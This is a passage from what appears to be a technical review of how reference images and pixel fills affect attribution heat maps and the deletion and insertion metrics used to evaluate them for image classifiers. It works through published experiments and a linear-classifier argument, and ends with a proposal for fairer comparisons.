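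Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods hold regardless, because all the methods share one reference. The results of Kim and colleagues contradict this reasoning, because the methods in each row also shared one reference and their order still changed from row to row. To support the claim, Myana and colleagues would have to run the competing methods with the other eleven references.

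### Measuring agreement between maps

None of these four works compares maps from different references by rank correlation or overlap, which would be the most direct way to measure how much the explanation changes. Brunke and colleagues compute distances between maps, but only for repeated runs with the same reference. Myana and colleagues compute distances between the map of a picture and the maps of slightly altered copies of it.

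A rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Overlap compares only the highest-ranked pixels. In the six-pixel example, the last three pixels get equal credit with a black reference, and only one of them gets credit with a blurred reference. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.45. One of the three credited pixels appears in both maps, so the overlap is 0.33.

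The overlap between two explanation maps needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two unrelated maps each mark 20% of the image, they share 4% of it on average and together cover 36%, so their overlap (the shared area divided by the total area covered) is about 0.11.

Random methods such as RISE also need a comparison between repeated runs with the same reference. Suppose that two runs have a rank correlation of 0.95 when both use a blurred reference or both use grey, but 0.70 when one uses blurred and the other grey. Most of the disagreement then comes from the reference. If runs with the same reference have a correlation of only 0.72, and the blurred and grey runs still have 0.70, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the random masks. This comparison would also remove the need to discard pictures on which RISE doesn't give stable results, so it could include the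 611 that Brunke and colleagues had to leave out.

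## Can deletion and insertion scores show which reference image is best?

A deletion test replaces pixels, so it needs a reference image of its own, and the choice of that image may affect which heat map scores better. If one map of a picture was made with a blurred reference and another with a black one, the test may give a better score to whichever map was made with the same kind of image that the test uses. From here on, "fill" means the image that supplies pixels in the test, and "reference" means the one used to make the map.

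### Why RISE uses two fills

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion to avoid creating false evidence. When the test restores pixels onto a plain canvas, the restored region has a sharp outline. If that outline is oval, the classifier may recognise a balloon. A blurred canvas produces softer edges. They also report that the blurred canvas gave all methods higher insertion scores, but this is a poor reason to prefer it. The scores may have risen only because the canvas still contained evidence for the class.

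For deletion, they used a constant colour because blurring small regions hardly lowers the class probability. They describe the aim of the test as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. A fill that adds false evidence also fools the classifier quickly, so this aim conflicts with their worry about false evidence, such as shapes the classifier mistakes for balloons.

Using zeros for deletion and blur for insertion became standard, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel still do so in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). If a map does well on one score and badly on the other, the difference in fill may be the reason. Møller and colleagues state that with a single fill, the insertion score would be 1 minus the deletion score. That is true of their formula, in which deletion removes the least important pixels first and so runs insertion backwards. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues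 removes the most important pixels first, so the two scores come from different images and can disagree even with a single fill.

Møller and colleagues also train a network to produce rankings with high insertion scores. At each training step they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, replace the others, and measure how closely the classifier's output matches its output for the whole image. They have to choose a fill for this training too, so the network learns the ranking that works best with that fill.

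### A flamingo with two winners

Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map of a flamingo, using ResNet-50 and replacing one pixel at a time. In the deletion test (their "most relevant first"), RISE scored better when the replacement pixels came from a blurred copy (σ = 10), but Grad-CAM scored better when they were the average colour. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM scored better with the blurred copy.

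Brunke and colleagues also found that their RISE map, made with the average colour, got a better deletion score with the blurred fill than with the average colour. At least for this picture, this contradicts Petsiuk and colleagues' expectation that a constant colour works better for deletion. Brunke and colleagues conclude that testing a map with its own reference doesn't improve its score.

That conclusion doesn't settle whether a map has an advantage over its rivals when the test uses its own reference. Here are invented scores for two maps, where higher is better:

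| Map | Average-colour fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Made with the average colour | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Made with a blurred copy | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The first map scores higher with blur than with its own reference, as in the experiment. But each map scores higher than the other only when the fill matches its own reference. Brunke and colleagues would have needed a second RISE map, made with blur, to detect this kind of bias.

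Scores on single pictures are also weak evidence. With the same fill, Grad-CAM beat RISE on one of their pictures and lost on another. Averaging over many pictures helps, but they point out that the scores are not normalised. If the classifier starts with a probability of 0.4, the area above the deletion curve can't exceed 0.4, while a picture that starts at 0.9 can contribute up to 0.9. Confident predictions therefore have more influence on the average.

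### Testing references on 1,000 pictures

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares references more directly. Sturmfels and colleagues made integrated gradients maps for 1,000 correctly classified pictures with each of several references. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the average colour or a blurred copy, and recorded what fraction of the original logit remained. Both the blurred reference and the blurred fill had σ = 20. They used a random ranking as a control.

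References drawn from training photographs and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also used blur. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that this reference matched the test and asked whether the noise reference would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise, but they left that experiment for later.

In a second test, they found each map's centre of mass and replaced the pixels in a box around it. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random values. Objects in these photographs tend to be near the middle, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place. The test also reduces each map to a single point, so most differences between the references' maps are lost.

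### Why a fill favours its own reference

Picard and colleagues show that the problem exists even for a linear classifier, whose score is Σ w_i x_i + b. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the score by w_i x_i. An early drop lowers every later point on the curve, so replacing the pixels with the largest w_i x_i first gives the best deletion score. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranks pixels in this order. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients give the same ranking when their reference is also zero, so all four methods get the best possible score.

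Their other result is for a fill that adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The change in score then depends only on w_i, not on the pixel's original value. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by w_i, are optimal for this fill.

The direction of this result seems to be wrong. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, by w_i/2 on average. If two pixels have weights of 2 and 1, the average rise after the first change is 1 when the pixel with the larger weight is changed first and 0.5 when the other is. After both changes, the average rise is 1.5 in either order. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so the best order is the reverse of the gradient's. The gradient's order would be optimal if the noise were subtracted. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best order depends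 only on the weights, unlike the order for a zero fill, so different maps still score best under the two fills.

Neither result covers blur, but the argument extends to any fill r that is fixed before the test begins. This extension isn't in Picard and colleagues' paper. After k replacements, the score of a linear classifier is

f(x) − Σ w_i (x_i − r_i), summed over the first k pixels in the ranking

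By the same reasoning, the best order puts the largest w_i(x_i − r_i) first. That expression is the integrated gradients attribution with r as the reference. A map therefore gets the best possible deletion score when the test uses the same reference image that was used to make the map, whether that is a blurred copy or a black image.

A classifier that adds up three pixels, each with a weight of 1, shows the effect. Pixel A lies inside a bright area, and pixels B and C are finer details:

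| Pixel | Original value | Blurred value | Attribution with black | Attribution with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The black reference ranks them A, B, C, and the blurred reference ranks them B, C, A. The deletion scores of the two rankings are as follows, with lower scores being better:

| Ranking | Black fill | Blurred fill |
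|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (black reference) | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| B, C, A (blurred reference) | 0.98 | 1.39 |

Each reference image scores best when the test uses its own fill, even though the classifier and the picture are the same. The scores can't show which reference is better because the choice of fill determines the result.

Insertion doesn't help, because for a linear classifier and a single fill it always ranks maps the same way as deletion. Restoring the first k pixels over the fill gives a score of f(r) + Σ w_i(x_i − r_i), so the same pixel order is best for both tests. At every k, the insertion and deletion curves add up to f(x) + f(r), which is the same for all maps.

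The derivation doesn't apply to infilling, because a generator may change the pixels it has filled in as the hole grows. In a real network, integrated gradients generally doesn't give the best order, so a fill that matches the reference is likely, but not certain, to help. The results of Sturmfels and colleagues partly fit this. Noise and training photographs both average out to roughly the average colour, so a test that fills with that colour should favour them, and a blurred fill should favour the blurred reference. But noise and training photographs also did well with the blurred fill, which the linear case doesn't explain.

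### Rankings on a real network

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eleven fills. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly from one fill to another, and the researchers warn that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. The ranking by insertion score stayed much the same.

A stable ranking in this test may not show which maps best explain the classifier, because 80% of the score came from out-of-distribution pictures. Picard and colleagues think that insertion favours the maps that bring the picture back into distribution in the fewest steps. Such maps could rank highest with any fill, even if they don't mark what the classifier uses in the original picture.

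This explanation is plausible, since in the linear case insertion depends on the fill as much as deletion does, but it was not tested directly. One test would be to recompute the insertion scores using only the part of each curve where the pictures are close to the training data. If the ranking then changed with the fill, the stability would have come from the pictures unlike the training data. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as before and insertion was slightly unstable too.

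The fills did not include Gaussian blur, so the flamingo example is more direct evidence of how blur changes the rankings, but it is only one picture.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed a score that combines the two tests. Picard and colleagues give its definition:

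symmetric relevance gain = insertion score − deletion score

A higher value of the insertion score minus the deletion score is better, and both tests use the same fill. Kim and colleagues graded their maps with DiffID, which is the same kind of difference.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score can correct for maps in which the important pixels are scattered. Replacing many isolated pixels produces a speckled picture, which can disrupt a classifier's prediction whether or not those pixels matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to a comparison of attribution methods and concluded that the score falls both because the replaced pixels are isolated and because their information is lost. Suppose a map would score 0.60 on insertion and 0.20 on deletion without the speckle. If the speckle lowers both curves by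 0.10, the scores become 0.50 and 0.10. The map now looks worse on insertion and better on deletion, but the difference is still 0.40.

The insertion score minus the deletion score still depends on the fill. For a linear classifier, this difference equals f(x) + f(r) minus twice the deletion score, so it ranks maps exactly as deletion does. In the three-pixel example, each reference would still score best when it is also the fill.

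Blücher and colleagues found that their combined score gave more stable rankings of six attribution methods. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with twelve methods and ten fills on 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as its two parts. They suggest that the earlier test lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Rankings may well agree when the fills are similar, but the score would still be unsuitable for comparing weak and strong fills, such as a light blur and a plain colour.

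### How much of the fall is due to blur artefacts

Brocki and Chung kept blur as the fill, at σ = 14, and tried to limit the damage done by its artefacts, meaning any loss of accuracy that doesn't come from lost information. They replaced up to 40% of the pixels and measured how far ResNet-50's accuracy fell. Let F be the accumulated fall when the most important pixels go first, and U the fall when the least important go first. Each has an information part and an artefact part:

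F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A

Only F and U are measurable. To estimate the artefacts, Brocki and Chung also blurred each picture with the mask of another, randomly chosen picture, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. A borrowed mask contains no useful information about the picture, so both orders should remove the same amount of evidence on average. If F^s and U^s are the falls with borrowed masks, the difference F^s − U^s should then be due to artefacts alone. Assuming that a map's own masks cause the same amount of artefacts as borrowed ones,

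F_A − U_A ≈ F^s − U^s

Since U_A can't be larger than U if U_I is at least zero, it follows that

F_A ≤ U + F^s − U^s

In their final calculation, they take U and U^s from squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest U, and count any negative difference as zero. The results, with areas multiplied by 100, are:

| Ranking | Total fall F | Upper bound on artefacts | Largest share due to artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
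| Plain gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Integrated gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 37% |

If the bounds are right, artefacts can't explain why SmoothGrad beats integrated gradients. The fall caused by lost information is at least 16.3 for SmoothGrad and at most 14.8 for integrated gradients. The ranges for SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad overlap, so their order remains uncertain.

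This is the best attempt in these works to separate the two causes for blur, but its assumption about borrowed masks is questionable. Brocki and Chung argue that the artefacts are not specific to a picture, unlike those of adversarial examples, which come from optimisation. But a mask's border has a different effect along a heron's outline than in plain water. Masks made for a picture tend to follow its object, while borrowed masks can fall anywhere, so the two may not produce equal artefacts. The bound also fails if blurring the least important pixels raises accuracy by removing misleading evidence, because this makes U_I negative.

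Even a correct bound doesn't solve the problem of matching references. Brocki and Chung made their integrated gradients maps with a black reference but tested them with blur. By the linear argument, a blurred reference would probably have improved the integrated gradients row of the table, and the improvement would count as lost information rather than as an artefact.

### Retraining after the pixels are gone

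ROAR, the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, deals with unfamiliar pictures more directly. It trains a new network on images that already contain the fill, so the fill should no longer be unfamiliar to the network. A large fall in accuracy is supposed to show that the map marked the important pixels.

Sturmfels and colleagues describe how correlated features can make a correct map fail this test. Suppose a classifier recognises herons only by their heads, and a map marks the heads. After retraining on herons without heads, the new network may learn to recognise them by their legs and be just as accurate. The map then scores badly, even though it correctly marked what the original classifier used. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so such substitutes are common in photographs.

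A blurred fill adds another difficulty, because the new network can learn to recognise blurred heads that may have been useless to the original one. A comparison of fills would then measure how much information each leaves for a newly trained network, and blur would look worse than it was for the classifier under study. The new network can also learn the class from the shape of the blurred region, since every heron leaves a heron-shaped patch if the maps outline the birds accurately.

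Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each combination of map, fill and removed fraction needs its own network. Five references, three fills and four fractions would require 60 networks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that evaluation strategies can require a prohibitive amount of computation and still give conflicting rankings.

### Painting in the runner-up class

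Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace the marked pixels with something specific. Suppose that a classifier's first choice for a picture is "heron" and its second is "egret". Their test works as follows:

1. Take the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the picture, in patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Ask Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows text prompts, to repaint those patches with the prompt "egret".
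3. Run the classifier again. If its first choice is now "egret", the map earns points, and otherwise it earns none.
4. Make a new map for "egret" and give more points if its most important pixels lie in the repainted area or were already important for "egret" in the original picture.

In tests that blur pixels, delete them or replace them with an average colour, a change to any class usually counts as a success. Cohen and colleagues show examples in which applying each of these methods to randomly chosen pixels changed the prediction, although most of the content was still visible. Requiring a change to a particular rival class excludes odd changes, such as from "heron" to "jigsaw puzzle".

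They judged each test by how well it separates real attribution methods from random maps. For each network, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the distance between the average real method and a random map:

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
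| Repainting as the runner-up | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, blur, the average colour and repainting all scored between 0.54 and 0.59. Blur separated real maps from random ones much better than the other simple fills on two of the three convolutional networks, and only slightly worse than repainting on ResNet-50. This supports using blur as a fill, though not necessarily as a reference. Separation from random maps is also only a minimum requirement, because a test could reject random maps every time and still rank the real methods in the wrong order.

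In a user study, 22 people overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test ranked best to the one that an older test ranked best. But people can't see what a classifier uses, and they may prefer maps that cover the object neatly. The new test may also favour such maps because it averages each map over 16-pixel patches, which suits coarse methods like Grad-CAM better than the scattered maps of SmoothGrad. On the convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new one ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, higher.

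The repainting test also measures something different. A prediction can change to "egret" because the generator painted a convincing egret, even if the removed pixels had contributed little to "heron". Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object, though it may sometimes do so in a smaller area too. The test is also limited to classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50 and VGG.

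### What a fair test needs

A comparison of references should use several fills, including some that match none of the references. To compare a blurred reference with a black one, for example, an experimenter could score both maps with blur, black, noise and shuffled pixels. If the blurred reference's map wins only when the fill is blur, the result is little evidence that the reference is better. If it wins with the other three fills as well, the result is hard to attribute to a matching fill. The experimenter should report insertion and deletion results separately for each fill, and include a random ranking to show how much any replacement lowers the score. The comparison should also cover several blur widths.

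Agreement across fills could still reflect a weakness they share, such as making the picture unfamiliar to the classifier. Checking for that requires pictures from which parts can be removed without a fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of synthetic birds whose parts can be removed individually. The program that renders the birds can draw the same bird without its beak, so the experimenter can measure how much removing the beak changes the classifier's score.

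Such pictures would make it possible to test reference images without deletion scores. Suppose that drawing a bird without its beak lowers the classifier's score by 0.40. If blurring the beak lowers the score by 0.15, blur understates the effect of the missing beak by 0.25. If covering the beak with grey lowers the score by 0.55, grey overstates the effect by 0.15. Repeating this for every part of many birds, at several blur widths, would give an average error for each reference image.

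The classifier's training set needs to include some birds with missing parts, or the beakless bird may itself be out of distribution. The result would also apply only to questions about missing parts, not to what fine detail adds to the score.
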